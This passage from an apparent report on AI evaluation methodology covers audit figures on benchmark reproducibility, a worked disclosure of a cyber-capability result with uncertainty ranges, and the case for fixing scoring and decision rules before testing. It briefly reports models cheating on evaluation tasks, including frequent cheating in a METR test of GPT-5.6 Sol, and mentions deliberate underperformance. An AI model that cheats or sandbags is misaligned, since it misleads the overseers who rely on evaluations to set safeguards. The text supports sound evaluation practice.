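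Reuel and colleagues also audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

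These figures describe AI benchmarks in general, so dangerous-capability reports may be better or worse. Some of the missing settings may also appear in documents the automated system did not process. Still, the disagreement between organisations is a strong reason not to rely on an interval from a single source, because two careful evaluators may well get scores further apart than either one's sampling interval would suggest.

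### A disclosure for the running example

The developer could report its result in about 140 words:

> The model passed 60 of 200 cyber tasks (30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 36% for sampling error alone). For an attacker with better tools and a larger token budget, the developer estimates 49% (95% range 36% to 61%). This range allows for a grader that misses about 25% of successes and passes 2% of failures, as measured on 200 earlier runs. It also depends on two judgements, that the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 tasks on which it cheated had it not cheated, and that better elicitation might raise the odds of success by up to half. Without those two adjustments, the estimate is 39% (29% to 49%). The range does not account for deliberate underperformance or for differences between these tasks and real attacks. The developer's policy, fixed before the test,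 requires stronger safeguards unless the upper end of the range is below 40%, so the developer has applied them.

The disclosure starts with the raw count so that readers can repeat the calculation with their own assumptions. It also shows that the decision doesn't depend on the two judgements, because the upper end is still 49% without them. Both ranges assume that the tasks are independent. If the tasks came in families of similar ones, the developer would have to widen the ranges and say so in the disclosure.

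A technical appendix could add the range for each set of assumptions, the grader's results on the labelled runs, and the logs of the flagged runs. Some of these logs might help attackers, so the developer may have to share those only with a regulator or an outside evaluator.

### Can a wide range justify any decision?

Critics of wide ranges worry that they give a developer too much freedom. With a range of 36% to 61%, a developer that wants to release its model can say nobody has proved the model is over the threshold. A competitor could use the same range to argue that the release is reckless. A narrow interval at least seems to force a decision, even if it misses the true value.

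The solution is to set both the scoring rule and the decision rule before the test. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should agree on thresholds during the design phase, so that the thresholds are "not debated during evaluation". They also recommend making each threshold clear enough that experts can agree on whether a result exceeds it. A threshold of 40% doesn't meet this standard by itself, because experts can disagree about which part of the range to compare with it.

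Before the first run, the developer should write down the quantity it will estimate, how it will treat flagged runs, how it will correct grader errors and what it assumes about elicitation. It should also state which end of the range it will compare with the threshold and what it will do for each outcome of that comparison. Evaluation Cards leave most such commitments to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data.

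The choice of decision rule affects the developer's incentives. If the developer must strengthen its safeguards unless the upper end of the range is below 40%, a wide range makes the stronger safeguards harder to avoid. With a combined standard deviation of 6.5 points, only a model with an estimate below about 27% could avoid them. An unlimited number of tasks would raise this limit only to about 31%, because the structural uncertainty would remain. This rule therefore gives the developer a good reason to repair faulty tasks and label more runs. If the developer had to act only once the lower end passed 40%, a careless evaluation that produced a wide range would help it avoid the stronger safeguards.

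The stricter rule also gives the developer an incentive to narrow the range with convenient assumptions. In the running example, even the most favourable assumptions about cheating and elicitation leave the upper end at 49%. To bring it below 40%, the developer would have to ignore the grader's errors. If the developer had committed in writing to correct for these errors, that omission would be easy to spot.

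An evaluator may need to change its scoring plan after seeing results it did not anticipate. METR had a standard rule for cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR did not trust the result under that rule. If METR had simply followed its plan, it would have published one misleading number. A developer in this position should report the results under both the original rule and any new one, and explain why it changed the rule. If the two results lead to different decisions, it should apply the stronger safeguards until it has repaired the test.

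A developer could also fix a lenient rule in advance, such as one that assumes no elicitation gap. Outsiders can object only if they can see the rule, and can check that the developer followed it only if someone else holds a dated copy. Companies that sign the EU Code already send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, so they could send the plan for each important evaluation there too.
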